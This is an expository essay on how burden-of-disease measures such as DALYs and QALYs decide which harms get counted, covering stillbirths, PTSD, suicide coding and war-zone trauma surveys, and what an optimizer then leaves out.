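# How the choice of measurable harms shapes what AI systems optimize and ignore

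## How a harm becomes a number that a system can optimize

People choose the quantity that an AI system optimizes, and a harm affects what the system does only if it changes that quantity. Health agencies faced the same constraint long before machine learning. An official choosing between a vaccine and a heart clinic needs a common unit for what each would prevent. To build that unit, someone has to decide which losses to count, how to recognize a case, and how much each kind of case matters relative to the others.

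The most widely used unit of health loss leaves out stillbirth. The Global Burden of Disease study, a recurring estimate of health loss worldwide, reports its results in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. *Recognising stillbirth as a loss of life* (Dandona and Solberg, 2023) compares two deaths. A baby born alive at 24 weeks of gestation who dies straight after birth adds about 86 DALYs, the most that any death can add, while a baby who dies in the womb at 40 weeks, just before delivery, adds none. Almost 2 million babies were stillborn in 2023, according to UNICEF's *Standing Up for Stillbirth* (2025), which counts deaths from the 28th week onward. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* gives a world total of 2.80 billion DALYs for that year. The total includes none of these stillbirths, although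 disorders of newborns are its second-largest cause, after ischaemic heart disease.

The GBD has listed stillbirths separately from the DALY total. *Global report on preterm birth and stillbirth (6 of 7)* warns that agencies that tie spending to DALYs may take the separate figure less seriously, leaving interest groups to lobby for it.

Procter, Gonçalves and colleagues (2023) show in *Maternal immunisation against Group B Streptococcus* how giving stillbirths no value can change a decision. They modelled a vaccine, given in pregnancy, against a bacterium that causes stillbirths as well as sepsis and meningitis in infants. For 183 countries, they converted the health gains into money and subtracted the costs. Under their least favourable assumptions, which gave a stillbirth no value, the vaccine was a net loss in Central and Southern Asia, in Europe and Northern America, and in Oceania. When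 they gave each stillbirth the same value as a newborn's death and kept the other assumptions, the vaccine became a net gain in all three regions. In Central and Southern Asia, the programme has a net cost of about $113 million and gains roughly 150,000 healthy years from preventing infant disease and another 180,000 from preventing stillbirths. The result changed there because counting the stillbirths lowers the cost of a healthy year from about $750 to about $340.

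That model is of a vaccine that was not yet licensed, so it is evidence about the arithmetic, not about any government's decision to refuse a vaccine. The wider neglect of stillbirths fits the pattern but does not prove it. In *Stillbirths must be part of the conversation on newborn health*, Leisher (2025) points out that neither the Millennium nor the Sustainable Development Goals mention stillbirth, and that research on preventing it receives a few million dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for newborn health. But Leisher also blames a belief that stillbirths are inevitable, and Dandona and Solberg describe shame that keeps parents from mourning in public, so the missing DALYs are probably one cause among several.

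### From category to optimization

A harm reaches an optimizing system through six steps.

1. Category: someone names a type of harm and defines it well enough for others to count cases.
2. Detection rule: someone sets the procedure that decides whether an event is a case, such as a death certificate, a survey question or a software classifier.
3. Weight: someone chooses the number that says how much one unit of this harm counts against one unit of another.
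4. Sum: an analyst multiplies the cases by their weights and adds the results.
5. Objective: an institution adopts that sum, or something that contains it, as the quantity to reduce.
6. Optimization: an optimizer searches the available options for the one that does best on the objective.

An optimizer can be a committee with a spreadsheet or an algorithm that adjusts a model's internal settings millions of times. The logic is the same. If option *a* leads to *n*₁(*a*) detected cases of one harm, *n*₂(*a*) of another and so on, the objective is

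*H*(*a*) = *w*₁*n*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*n*₂(*a*) + …

where each *w* is a weight, and the optimizer picks the affordable option with the lowest *H*. Two options that differ only in a harm with no term in the sum receive the same score. (A later section takes up the formal result on what a strong optimizer then does to the missing harm.)

Most objectives of this kind are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. One example is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that, since the 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, the DALY's severity weights have covered only losses of health, not wider losses of well-being. A ministry that minimises DALYs because it wants people's lives to go well therefore relies on well-being improving as health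 losses fall.

### A DALY and a QALY worked by hand

The DALY adds years of life lost (YLL) to years lived with disability (YLD):

DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

YLD = cases × duration in years × disability weight

For lasting conditions, the GBD now simplifies the last line to the number of people living with the condition during the year × the disability weight. The disability weight, which comes from surveys, runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. For remaining life expectancy, the GBD takes the longest that any country has recorded at each age and applies it to everyone.

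Suppose an infection passes through a town. Ten people die at an age when the table gives them 25 more years, which makes 10 × 25 = 250 YLL. Another thousand are ill for 73 days, a fifth of a year, at a weight of 0.1, which makes 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 YLD. Two hundred residents live with nerve damage from this outbreak and earlier ones, at a weight of 0.25, which adds 200 × 0.25 = 50 YLD. The town's burden for the year is 250 + 20 + 50 = 320 DALYs.

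The nerve damage could also be measured by counting new cases. If 20 people develop it each year and each has it for ten years, 20 × 10 × 0.25 gives the same 50 YLD. The two methods can give different results when the number of new cases changes. If nobody develops nerve damage the following year, counting new cases gives zero YLD, while counting everyone living with the condition gives 180 people, or 45 YLD.

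The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, measures health gained, so its scale is the reverse of a harm scale. A year in full health is worth 1, being dead is worth 0, and a few states that people rate as worse than death fall below 0. The years a person spends in each state are multiplied by that state's quality weight, and the results are added up. A patient who would live four years at a weight of 0.5 without treatment (2 QALYs) and six years at 0.75 with it (4.5 QALYs) gains 2.5 QALYs from the treatment. If the treatment costs $50,000, each QALY costs $20,000, and a health service that pays up to a fixed amount per QALY can decide whether to fund it.

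Some analysts convert between quality-adjusted and disability-adjusted life years by treating a disability weight as one minus the quality weight. Turner and colleagues advise caution because quality weights usually reflect local preferences about living in a health state, while disability weights reflect judgments of who is healthier. A Belgian comparison found that the two weights rise and fall together, but not linearly.

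### Three ways a harm goes missing

Some harms have no category in the measure, as with stillbirth in the DALY. *Stillbirths* explains that the standard formula cannot supply a value, because it multiplies deaths by life expectancy at the age of death, which is set at zero for a stillbirth. Adding a category therefore means choosing how much loss to count for each stillbirth. Economic studies of care in pregnancy often go to the opposite extreme from the GBD. *How are maternal and fetal outcomes incorporated when measuring benefits of interventions* finds that the most common method of including the fetus in these studies counts a stillbirth as the loss of an entire lifetime of QALYs, the highest loss possible. The review objects that this treats the fetus as a wholly separate person and can favour the fetus over the mother where their interests conflict, such as over when to deliver if she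 has high blood pressure.

A harm can also have a category but no data. According to UNICEF, one country in three does not produce quality data on stillbirths. Fewer than half of the countries with estimates report whether the baby died before or during labour, which health services need to know to decide where to intervene. Missing records need not be treated as zero, but someone has to decide that the gap is worth filling with estimates. United Nations statisticians, for example, publish stillbirth estimates drawn from data across 195 countries.

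A harm can also be measured but given too little weight. Turner and colleagues note a long dispute over the low disability weight for blindness. Critics argue that surveys asking which of two people is healthier will understate a permanent impairment in someone who is otherwise well. In the extreme case, the harm gets no weight. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets pollution limits. Researchers can still count the illnesses, but a comparison in dollars will include the cost of cleaner air and omit the illness it prevents.

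The town's nerve damage shows how these failures can affect a decision. Suppose the council can afford either a treatment that would remove the nerve damage, averting 50 DALYs, or a measure that would prevent the short illnesses, averting 20. With the full figures, the treatment ranks first. If the nerve damage has no category or no data, the treatment scores zero and ranks second. It also ranks second if the weight is set at 0.05 instead of 0.25, because it then scores 200 × 0.05 = 10. The two programmes tie at a weight of 0.1, so an error reverses the ranking only if it puts the weight below that. A weight of 0.15 would be badly wrong, but the treatment would still rank first.

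A harm with no category or no data is harder to find than an underweighted one, because the total is the same as if the harm had never happened. An underweighted harm still has a line in the table, where a critic can see and contest the number.

### What an evaluation admits and shuts out

In the third chapter of *Development as Freedom*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2000) characterises every method of evaluation by its "informational basis": the facts it needs to reach a judgment and, just as important, the facts it excludes. He mainly criticises the reliance on income. The book also compares African American men with men in China and in the Indian state of Kerala, using figures from the early 1990s. The Americans were many times richer, even after correction for living costs, but fewer of them survived to old age. Anyone who judges deprivation by income alone will put the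 Americans far ahead, and more precise income data will not correct the error.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) applied the idea to voting. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen traced this impossibility to the lack of information in votes about how well off people are compared with one another. Adding information about how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't remove the impossibility, but adding even rough comparisons of who is better or worse off does.

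A DALY total is calculated from deaths, ages, cases, durations and severity weights. It leaves out how the losses are distributed, so one person losing forty years counts the same as forty people losing one year each. *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)* describes this omission as a general feature of adding up utilities, which hides the state of those who are worse off. The DALY also leaves out most of a person's circumstances. Christopher Murray, who led the GBD, held that only health, age and sex should affect the count.

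One reason to ignore where people live when measuring harm is that life expectancy varies by country. At 40, it is lower in Rwanda than in France, so a measure that took account of this would count the death of a 40-year-old woman in Kigali as a smaller loss than the same death in Paris. But ignoring location also gives paraplegia the same weight in a mountain village without wheelchair access as in a city with ramps and lifts. The same exclusion can therefore prevent a formula from undervaluing poor people's deaths while hiding how much more they suffer from a disability.

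The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes Sen's view that an evaluation should not rule out whole classes of information in advance, and that people can often agree on a choice without agreeing on exact weights. If they value a unit of literacy at anywhere from a fifth to a half of a unit of health, they all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. Sen accepts that other pairs of options will stay unranked. An optimizer with a single numerical objective cannot leave them unranked, so someone has to choose the weights.

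### Values in the measure and values in its use

Schroeder, in *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, calls a measure value-laden if its makers adopted it or structured it in a particular way for value-based reasons. By this definition, a health statistic is not an ethical claim just because people chose its categories and weights. Two of his imaginary economists both discount the future benefits of a vaccine by 3% a year. Alice does so because a good study found a 3% yearly chance of a cheap cure that would make the vaccine unnecessary. Ellen does so because she thinks governments owe more to people alive now. Their numbers are identical, but only Ellen's are value-laden.

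The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) contains many value judgments. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) first counted the disability from a condition in the year the condition began, because Murray wanted to highlight current trends in disease. The 2010 edition switched to counting people living with a condition, because those who need services could otherwise be overlooked when new cases fall. Schroeder interprets each choice as a judgment about which policy decisions matter more.

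Other values enter only when somebody uses the measure. Schroeder gives the example of a person who measures the floor area of each apartment they are considering. Measuring does not imply that a square foot of closet is worth as much as a square foot of kitchen, but choosing an apartment by area alone does. Similarly, a statistician can add up healthy years lost at 20 and at 90 without holding that they matter equally, but a ministry that ranks its programmes by that total alone treats them as if they do.

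Turner and colleagues instead place this judgment within the conventional QALY framework itself. They list among its characteristics the rule that every QALY has equal value whoever gains it, or "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". Schroeder's account is more useful for assigning responsibility because it keeps the judgment with whoever turns a statistic into an objective. An optimizer set to minimise only DALYs is like the buyer who looks only at floor area, and the person who set that objective made the ethical choice, whatever the statisticians intended. Responsibility is harder to separate when the makers of a measure design it for planners from the start, as Murray's team did in 2010, because they base their design choices on how others will use it.

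## Which harms get a category in burden-of-disease statistics

The Global Burden of Disease study reports health loss by cause, using a fixed list that has 375 diseases and injuries in the 2023 edition. Twelve of them are mental disorders: major depressive disorder, dysthymia (a milder, long-lasting depression), anxiety disorders, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, autism, attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, conduct disorder, anorexia, bulimia, intellectual disability of unknown origin, and a group for other mental disorders. A condition that is not on the list gets no disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) of its own, however many people have it. Its effects may be counted under another cause, or they may be missing from the total.

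The list is a tree with four levels. The top level is divided into injuries, non-communicable diseases, and a group that combines infections with maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions. Mental disorders are one of 22 groups at the second level. Some third-level headings are divided further. Depressive disorders, for example, are split into major depression and dysthymia, but anxiety disorders have no subdivisions.

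The Scientific Council of the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study must approve new categories. According to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, the council considers policy relevance, the availability of data and the epidemiological profile of the condition. The 2023 edition added five categories, including Crohn's disease and electrocution. It dropped "other pandemic-related outcomes" because better data let analysts assign those outcomes to specific causes. Asking for data is reasonable, since estimates without any would be guesswork, but it favours harms that somebody already measures. If a harm has no category, a government has less reason to pay for the survey that would justify adding one.

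### How deaths and illnesses are assigned to causes

Analysts assign each death to exactly one cause, so that the deaths from all causes add up to the total. Death certificates often don't give a usable cause. A doctor may write "heart failure" without naming the disease behind it, or "cancer" without the type. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* (von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020) cites research on six high-income countries where 22% to 36% of deaths had ill-defined codes. Global Burden of Disease (GBD) analysts move these deaths to the causes they judge most probable, using regression models, fixed proportions and expert opinion.

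The number of deaths that a burden-of-disease study reassigns to other causes depends partly on which causes have their own category. Australian statisticians reassigned about 10% of their country's deaths for 2010, while the rules of the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) would have reassigned 18%. Most of the difference arose because the Australian list had a specific category for some of the causes that the GBD redistributed.

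A living patient can be counted under several conditions at once. Someone with two conditions, weighted 0.2 and 0.1, has a combined disability weight of 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28, slightly less than the sum of 0.3, so analysts reduce the weight of each condition to match. To estimate how often conditions overlap, they simulate a population in which having one condition doesn't change the chance of having another. In reality, many conditions tend to occur together. Santomauro, Miller and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* that the simulation therefore underestimates overlap, which makes the total too large.

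### Post-traumatic stress disorder has no row

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosis for people who develop a set of lasting symptoms after a traumatic event. It is not one of the GBD's 12 mental disorders. *The global burden of mental and substance use disorders among adolescents* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from the GBD's 2021 edition, lists it as one of nine conditions in the anxiety category, along with panic disorder, social phobia and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

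The grouping follows the fourth edition of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which classed PTSD as an anxiety disorder until its fifth edition, in 2013. The GBD accepts surveys based on any edition, but most of its surveys used the fourth, so its 2023 estimates still follow that edition for everything except autism, anorexia and bulimia. PTSD is therefore almost certainly still counted as an anxiety disorder, within the 55 million DALYs that the GBD attributes to that group.

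An analyst who wants the burden of PTSD alone has to calculate it separately. *The global burden of anxiety disorders in 2010* cites a World Health Organization working paper that estimated the global burden of PTSD for the year 2000. Two later studies of war, by overlapping teams, handled the lack of a separate PTSD category in opposite ways.

In *Applications of the epidemiological modelling outputs for targeted mental health planning*, Charlson, Lee and colleagues (2016) estimated the burden of PTSD in Syria. They took a PTSD rate of 12.9% from surveys in other conflict-affected populations and applied it to all Syrians, assuming that everyone had been exposed to traumatic events, which gave about 2.2 million cases. The GBD had no disability weights for PTSD, so they used those for anxiety disorders and estimated 244,141 years lived with disability (YLDs), with an uncertainty range from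 about 176,000 to 323,000. Major depression accounted for 246,859 YLDs, so a plan that counted only depression would have included about half the combined burden.

The figure is rough because no survey of Syrians was available and refugees were leaving the country fast enough to change the population that the team multiplied by. It still gives the order of magnitude of a harm that the standard list would have left out.

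Three years later, Charlson, van Ommeren and colleagues (2019), in *New WHO prevalence estimates of mental disorders in conflict settings*, declined to make the same calculation for conflict-affected populations in general because the GBD did not assess PTSD as a separate disorder. They did have data on PTSD. Of the 129 studies they had collected, 96 estimated how common it was, compared with 38 for anxiety disorders as a whole. They had even applied the GBD's split between mild, moderate and severe anxiety to PTSD.

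The study put the burden of anxiety disorders, including PTSD, at 23.2 YLDs per 1,000 people, compared with 3.5 worldwide. PTSD was therefore merged with other anxiety disorders, not given a value of zero. It made up about seven in ten of the anxiety cases in the study's model and had the same severity split, which implies about 16 YLDs per 1,000 people. The Syrian estimate was 13.1.

Merging matters most when people use the categories to plan services. For the Syrian study, the team calculated how many health workers the country would need, using a costing tool from mhGAP, the World Health Organization's programme for expanding mental health care. The tool did not include anxiety disorders, so a patient with only PTSD would not have added to the staffing estimate. For anxiety disorders, the team therefore used the tool's treatment packages for depression, without the hospital stays. They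 found that the number of mental health workers would have to rise from about 50 to 1,600 over 15 years to cover both disorders.

The merger may also lower the total. For places with few surveys, the GBD predicts how common a disorder is from other facts about the country. Santomauro and colleagues list deaths from war and other shocks among the predictors of major depression. The predictors of anxiety disorders are COVID-19 deaths and how many people report worry in the Gallup World Poll. Worry presumably increases in wartime, so the anxiety model may reflect war indirectly, but it has no direct measure of war, which causes much PTSD. This affects much of the world, because 75 countries and territories had no survey data on any of the 12 disorders.

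There are reasons to keep counting PTSD under anxiety disorders, but they support caution about the precision of a separate estimate more than they support having none. PTSD's symptoms overlap with those of other anxiety disorders, and a single category counts a person with both PTSD and a phobia only once. To estimate PTSD separately, analysts would have to work out the overlap. They would also need surveys from countries at peace, where PTSD may be less well measured than in the conflict studies.

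### Suicide counts as an injury

The GBD attributes almost no deaths to mental illness. Anorexia is the only mental disorder it counts as an underlying cause of death, with an estimated 237 deaths and 13,300 years of life lost worldwide in 2023. It lists deaths from self-harm separately, under injuries.

Suppose a woman has depression for two years, at a disability weight of 0.4, and then kills herself when her remaining life expectancy is 60 years. Her illness adds 0.8 DALYs to the depression category, and her death adds 60 to the self-harm category. The total is right, but anyone who compares the two categories will conclude that her depression was a minor problem.

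The rule prevents double counting. If her death counted under both headings, the total would include 60 years that nobody lost. Moving all suicides to mental disorders would also overstate the deaths those disorders cause, because not every suicide results from one. The GBD already has a method for this kind of problem, which it uses for risk factors such as smoking. Its analysts estimate what share of the deaths from each disease would not have happened without the exposure, and they report that share separately from the cause list. Santomauro and colleagues think the same could be done for mental disorders where the evidence exists, covering homicide and physical illness as well as suicide, and they call the work a priority.

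Whether the present rule distorts a decision depends on how the decision-maker uses the numbers. A ministry will credit depression treatment with every year it saves if it models the treatment's full effect, including the suicides prevented, and looks at the total across all categories. If it instead divides its budget in proportion to each category's burden, it will leave out the years saved by preventing suicides, because those deaths aren't counted under depression.

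The leftover group of mental disorders consists of people with a personality disorder and no other mental or substance use disorder. A patient with both a personality disorder and depression appears only under depression, so any disability the personality disorder adds goes unrecorded. The GBD plans to give personality disorders their own category. Alcohol and drug use disorders have a separate group at the second level of the tree, although clinics often treat them together with mental illness. Santomauro and colleagues note that leaving them out of the mental disorders group understates the burden on mental health services.

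### Stillbirth and distress below a diagnosis

Adding a category for PTSD would mostly move DALYs that are already in the total, but adding one for stillbirths would increase the total. If each of the almost 2 million stillbirths in 2023 counted for 86 DALYs, the figure Dandona and Solberg give for a newborn's death, they would add around 170 million DALYs, as many as all mental disorders combined. Mental disorders' share of the total would then fall from 6.1% to about 5.8%, although nobody's mental health had changed. A disease's percentage of the world's burden therefore depends on which other harms are counted.

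The total also excludes the parents' grief and a child's fear during months of shelling, unless either develops into something that meets the criteria for a listed disorder. *Input Data and Methodological Summary for Anxiety disorders* restricts the count to cases that reach the diagnostic threshold in the DSM or the World Health Organization's equivalent, the International Classification of Diseases.

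Because the DALY is a sum, small losses can matter if enough people have them. If a war left a million people with a year of distress that deserved a weight of 0.02, the loss would be 20,000 YLDs, the same as for 100,000 people with a year of a disorder weighted at 0.2. But undiagnosed distress has no weight, so the first group's distress adds nothing to the total. The Syrian study quotes joint guidance from humanitarian agencies that warns against planning only for PTSD and depression, because people in emergencies have many other psychological and social problems.

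A threshold is still useful because it lets researchers compare surveys from different countries and keeps ordinary mourning from being classed as an illness. Lowering it would be a poor way to recognise grief, since the DALY measures loss of health and many bereaved people are healthy. The absence of DALYs does not show that bereaved people have lost nothing, so a planner who cares about grief needs another measure alongside the DALY.

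### How far the rules lower the share of mental disorders

Santomauro and colleagues estimate that mental disorders caused 171 million DALYs in 2023 (uncertainty range 127 to 228 million), or 6.1% of the world total. The same disorders account for 17.3% of all years lived with disability, more than any other group at the same level of the cause list.

The two percentages differ so much because of the rule about deaths. The world's 2.80 billion DALYs consist of 990 million YLDs and about 1.81 billion YLL. Mental disorders have a large share of the first part and, with 13,300 YLL, practically none of the second:

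171 million ÷ 990 million = 17.3% of YLDs

171 million ÷ 2.80 billion = 6.1% of DALYs

Under this rule, mental disorders could not account for more than about 35% of total DALYs even if they caused all the disability in the world. If analysts reassigned 1% of YLL to mental disorders, their burden would grow by about 18 million DALYs and their share would rise from 6.1% to about 6.8%. Reassigning 5% would raise the share past 9%. The right percentage depends on how many suicides and other early deaths would not have happened without the disorder, which the GBD has not yet estimated.

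The PTSD rule affects the share much less. Giving PTSD its own row under mental disorders would change the 6.1% only by adding any cases that the anxiety model now misses. Under the current rule, though, nobody can tell how much of the 6.1% is due to trauma.

### What the DALY made visible

These omissions are easier to see because the GBD publishes its list and its rules. The older method, ranking diseases by the deaths they cause, leaves out far more. It counts only 237 deaths from mental disorders, all from anorexia, and depression does not appear. In DALYs, major depression accounts for 47.5 million and ranks 15th among the 304 causes at the most detailed level. Anxiety disorders rank 11th and schizophrenia ranks 41st. Together, the 12 mental disorders come close to the 193 million DALYs of ischaemic heart disease.

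Without a common unit for illness and death, a disease that disables people for decades but rarely appears on death certificates cannot be compared with one that kills. The case for quantification is strongest here, because it benefits the people whom death counts leave out.

Mental disorders rose from the 12th largest group by estimated DALYs in 1990, at 83.6 million, to the fifth largest in 2023. Their DALYs doubled, partly because the population grew, but the age-adjusted rate per person also rose by 29%. They moved up the ranking partly because deaths from infections fell. The trend is less certain than the ranking suggests, because recent surveys that show rising depression and anxiety come mostly from rich countries, and Santomauro and colleagues warn against assuming that the same has happened elsewhere.

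Counting mental disorders in burden-of-disease statistics has not brought most patients treatment. The Sustainable Development Goals recognise mental health, and the World Health Organization's action plan calls for doubling service coverage by 2030. Yet Santomauro and colleagues report that mental health still receives comparatively little government health spending. They earlier estimated that only 9.1% of people with major depression received minimally adequate treatment in 2021, and that the figure was below 5% in 90 countries.

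## How psychological trauma is measured in war zones

The estimate for Syria multiplied the population by a PTSD rate of 12.9%. Rates like this come from household surveys, whose results depend heavily on whom the researchers interview, how they translate the questions and how severe the symptoms must be for someone to count as a case. A 2015 survey of the Kashmir Valley is a useful example because the team recorded each of these choices and tested some of them.

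### One survey, from village to percentage

Housen, Lenglet and colleagues (2017) designed the survey in *Prevalence of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder in the Kashmir Valley* to represent every adult in the valley, where an insurgency against Indian rule began in 1989. In each of ten districts, they randomly selected 40 villages or town wards, giving larger places a higher chance of selection. They then chose 14 households in each place and one adult per household, and obtained 5,428 usable interviews. If nobody was home, the interviewers went to the house on the right, because they could not return another day. This favours people who spend the day at home, which may be one reason 65% of the respondents were women. Women were more likely to score as cases, so the team weighted the answers to correct the imbalance between the sexes.

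Studies that sample only one group, such as students, can give very different results from surveys of the wider community. Sakeena, Pervez and Lolansen (2026), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder among civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir*, compared 16 studies. Surveys of adults in the community found PTSD rates between 15.9% and 24.5%, while one study of college students, which used a different questionnaire, found a rate of 49.8%.

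Housen's team took its PTSD questions from the Harvard Trauma Questionnaire, a checklist of 16 symptoms such as nightmares, jumpiness and feeling detached. Respondents rate each symptom from 1 to 4, and their score is the average. The team translated and adapted this checklist and a similar one for depression and anxiety, the Hopkins Symptom Checklist. *Validation of mental health screening instruments in the Kashmir Valley, India* compares both with structured psychiatric interviews of 290 hospital outpatients. For depression, a score of 1.57 best separated patients with a diagnosis from the rest, and the conventional cut-off of 1.75 would have missed cases.

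The psychiatric interviews found too few cases of PTSD to set a local cut-off, so the team used the international cut-off of 2.0. The survey's estimate that 19% of adults had probable PTSD therefore depends on a threshold the team could not check in Kashmir. If 19% of the outpatients had PTSD, the interviews should have found about 55 cases. Outpatients are not a random sample of the valley, but the shortage of diagnoses is weak evidence that the checklist overcounts PTSD.

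A different cut-off can change the result even if every answer stays the same. *Gender Differences in Traumatic Experiences, PTSD, and Relevant Symptoms*, a study of displaced people in Iraq, used a cut-off of 2.5 for the same 16 symptoms. Someone who rates twelve symptoms at 2 and four at 3 averages 2.25, which counts as a probable case in Kashmir but not in Iraq. Local adjustments also go in different directions. The Kashmir team lowered the depression cut-off on the Hopkins checklist, while *Estimated prevalence rates and risk factors for common mental health problems* raised it to 2.1 for refugees in Türkiye.

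Researchers cannot always validate their questionnaires before using them. Ventevogel and Faiz (2018), in *Mental disorder or emotional distress?*, describe a survey they helped to run in eastern Afghanistan in 2002. Their funder wanted results quickly and turned down a request to validate the questionnaires first. The survey estimated the prevalence of PTSD symptoms at 20.4%, while a related survey with similar methods estimated it at 42.1%. When Ventevogel and Faiz later tested the Hopkins checklist against psychiatric interviews with 116 patients, the best cut-offs for women and men differed. They concluded that the earlier surveys had probably overstated mental disorders among women and understated them among men. In Pashtun society, they explain, a woman can gain standing by voicing her sorrow, while a man who shows his loses standing. Results based on a single cut-off therefore partly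 reflect how willing people are to express distress.

The first survey's report used the term "symptom rates" rather than "prevalence", but the distinction did not last. In 2009 the Afghan health minister said surveys showed that 66% of Afghans suffered from stress disorders and mental problems. Afghan colleagues of Ventevogel and Faiz felt that such figures did not match the country they knew. Still, Ventevogel and Faiz think the alarming numbers may have helped bring money and attention to mental health care.

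### Why checklists find too many cases

A checklist misses some cases of PTSD and wrongly flags some people who don't have it, and these errors don't cancel out where most people are healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults have PTSD, and a checklist correctly identifies 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It will count 80 real cases and 180 false ones, giving a prevalence of 26% when the true figure is 10%. If 400 of the 1,000 have PTSD, the same checklist will count 320 real cases and 120 false ones, giving 44%, which is close to the true 40%. The overcount is worst where the disorder is rare, so no single correction factor will suit every population.

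*Prevalence of Mental Disorders in the WHO Eastern Mediterranean Region* reports a pooled PTSD rate of 17% for studies that used screening tools and 6% for studies that used diagnostic interviews. The uncertainty ranges were so wide that the gap could be due to chance, but larger collections of surveys from war zones give firmer evidence that screening tools bias rates upward.

### Averaging surveys that range from 0% to 99%

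*Association of torture and other potentially traumatic events with mental health outcomes* (Steel, Chey and colleagues, 2009) covers 181 surveys of 81,866 refugees and other people affected by conflict, from 40 countries. PTSD rates ranged from 0% to 99%, with a weighted average of 30.6%. Small samples, nonrandom samples and self-report questionnaires tended to give higher rates. Differences in method accounted for 12.9% of the variation in PTSD rates and 27.7% of the variation in depression rates.

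After the team adjusted for method, reported torture explained a further 23.6% of the variation in PTSD, exposure to many kinds of traumatic event explained 10.8%, and time since the conflict explained 10%. The team added each factor separately, so these shares overlap and cannot be summed. What had happened to people seems to have mattered more than how researchers questioned them. But the 12.9% explained by method is probably an underestimate, because the team could record features such as sample size and type of instrument, not whether a translation was good or a cut-off suited the place.

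By coincidence, 12.9% is also the PTSD prevalence that Charlson, Flaxman and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression in conflict-affected populations*. They kept only surveys that represented the general population of a conflict area, and excluded samples of torture victims, former political detainees and refugees in Western countries. The PTSD rates still averaged 30.0%. A statistical model that adjusted for age and for differences between the surveys cut this to 12.9%, with an uncertainty range from 6.9% to 22.9%. In the model, symptom scales inflated estimates of PTSD 1.7 times and of depression 2.6 times. Even if every survey had used a scale, dividing 30.0% by 1.7 would lower it only to 17.6%, so other adjustments must account for the rest of the drop.

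The Syrian estimate used the adjusted rate. The raw average would have given about 5.1 million cases of PTSD instead of 2.2 million, and some 570,000 years lived with disability instead of 244,000. That is far above the top of the team's reported uncertainty range.

However, stricter methods do not always produce a lower figure. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Morina, Hoppen and Priebe, 2020) cites a pooled PTSD rate of 24% among adults, from studies that used both random samples and structured psychiatric interviews. It applies this rate to the 1.02 billion adults in 47 countries that had a war between 1989 and 2015, and estimates that nearly 240 million have PTSD. A rate of 12.9% would give about 130 million. Both estimates treat every adult in those countries as a war survivor, however far from the fighting they lived.

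The World Health Organization's 2019 estimates cover five disorders: depression, anxiety disorders, PTSD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Charlson and colleagues estimated that 22.1% of people in places with conflict in the previous ten years had at least one of them. They found that symptom scales overstated prevalence by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, and adjusted for it. The disorder was mild in 13.0% of the population, moderate in 4.0% and severe in 5.1%. A ministry could use the same study to plan care for all 22.1%, or only for the roughly 9% with a moderate or severe disorder. PTSD affected 15.3% of the population, but the researchers, using a severity split borrowed from anxiety disorders, could attribute no impairment to it in more than a quarter of those cases.

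War surveys have counted people with psychosis and bipolar disorder least, although these patients most need continuous care. The team found only two usable studies of psychosis, which put schizophrenia at 4.1% among displaced people in South Darfur and 0.34% in Timor-Leste. It found no usable studies of bipolar disorder. It used worldwide averages instead, 0.3% for schizophrenia and 0.6% for bipolar disorder, so its estimate could not reflect any increase that war might cause. If the Darfur figure held generally, about 8.9% of people would have a severe disorder instead of 5.1%. A single survey of displaced people is weak evidence for that, but the global average is also a guess.

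### The same people before and during a war

Most researchers who survey people in war zones question them only once, after the violence has started, so they have no earlier answers to compare. Brugger, Abu Hamad and colleagues (2025) could make that comparison in *Changes in psychological distress during conflict escalation in an adult population-based cohort* because they had interviewed adults in the Gaza Strip in 2020 and again in early 2023. In January 2025, 15 months into the war, they reached 677 of the same people by telephone.

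All three rounds used the 12-item General Health Questionnaire, which has questions about the past two weeks, such as whether a person has lost sleep over worry or felt able to make decisions. Each answer that suggests distress scores one point, and the team defined high distress as a score above 6. The share of people with high distress was 19.5% in 2020, 17.4% in 2023 and 67.2% in 2025. The same people answered each time, so a change in who took part cannot explain the rise. The switch from home visits to telephone calls might have affected some answers, but it seems unlikely to account for a change of about 50 percentage points.

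The size of the rise depends on the threshold. General population studies often use a score above 2. Among everyone interviewed in each round, including people who missed another round, 79.0% scored above 2 in 2023 and 98.2% did in 2025. In the same groups, the share above the higher threshold rose from 19.5% to 67.6%. Because most people were already above the lower threshold in 2023, that share could not rise much further, and using it would have made the deterioration during the war look modest.

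The questionnaire does not diagnose any disorder, and none of its questions mentions a traumatic event, a nightmare or a flashback, so the 67.2% is not a PTSD rate. Interpreting the answers also requires knowing the conditions in which people gave them. The biggest change, of 63 percentage points, was in whether people had been able to enjoy their normal day-to-day activities. The war had damaged or destroyed 92% of housing by then, and many of those who answered "no" may have had no normal activities left. A total score also hides differences between questions. On one question the answers improved, with the share who felt they couldn't overcome their difficulties falling by 22 points.

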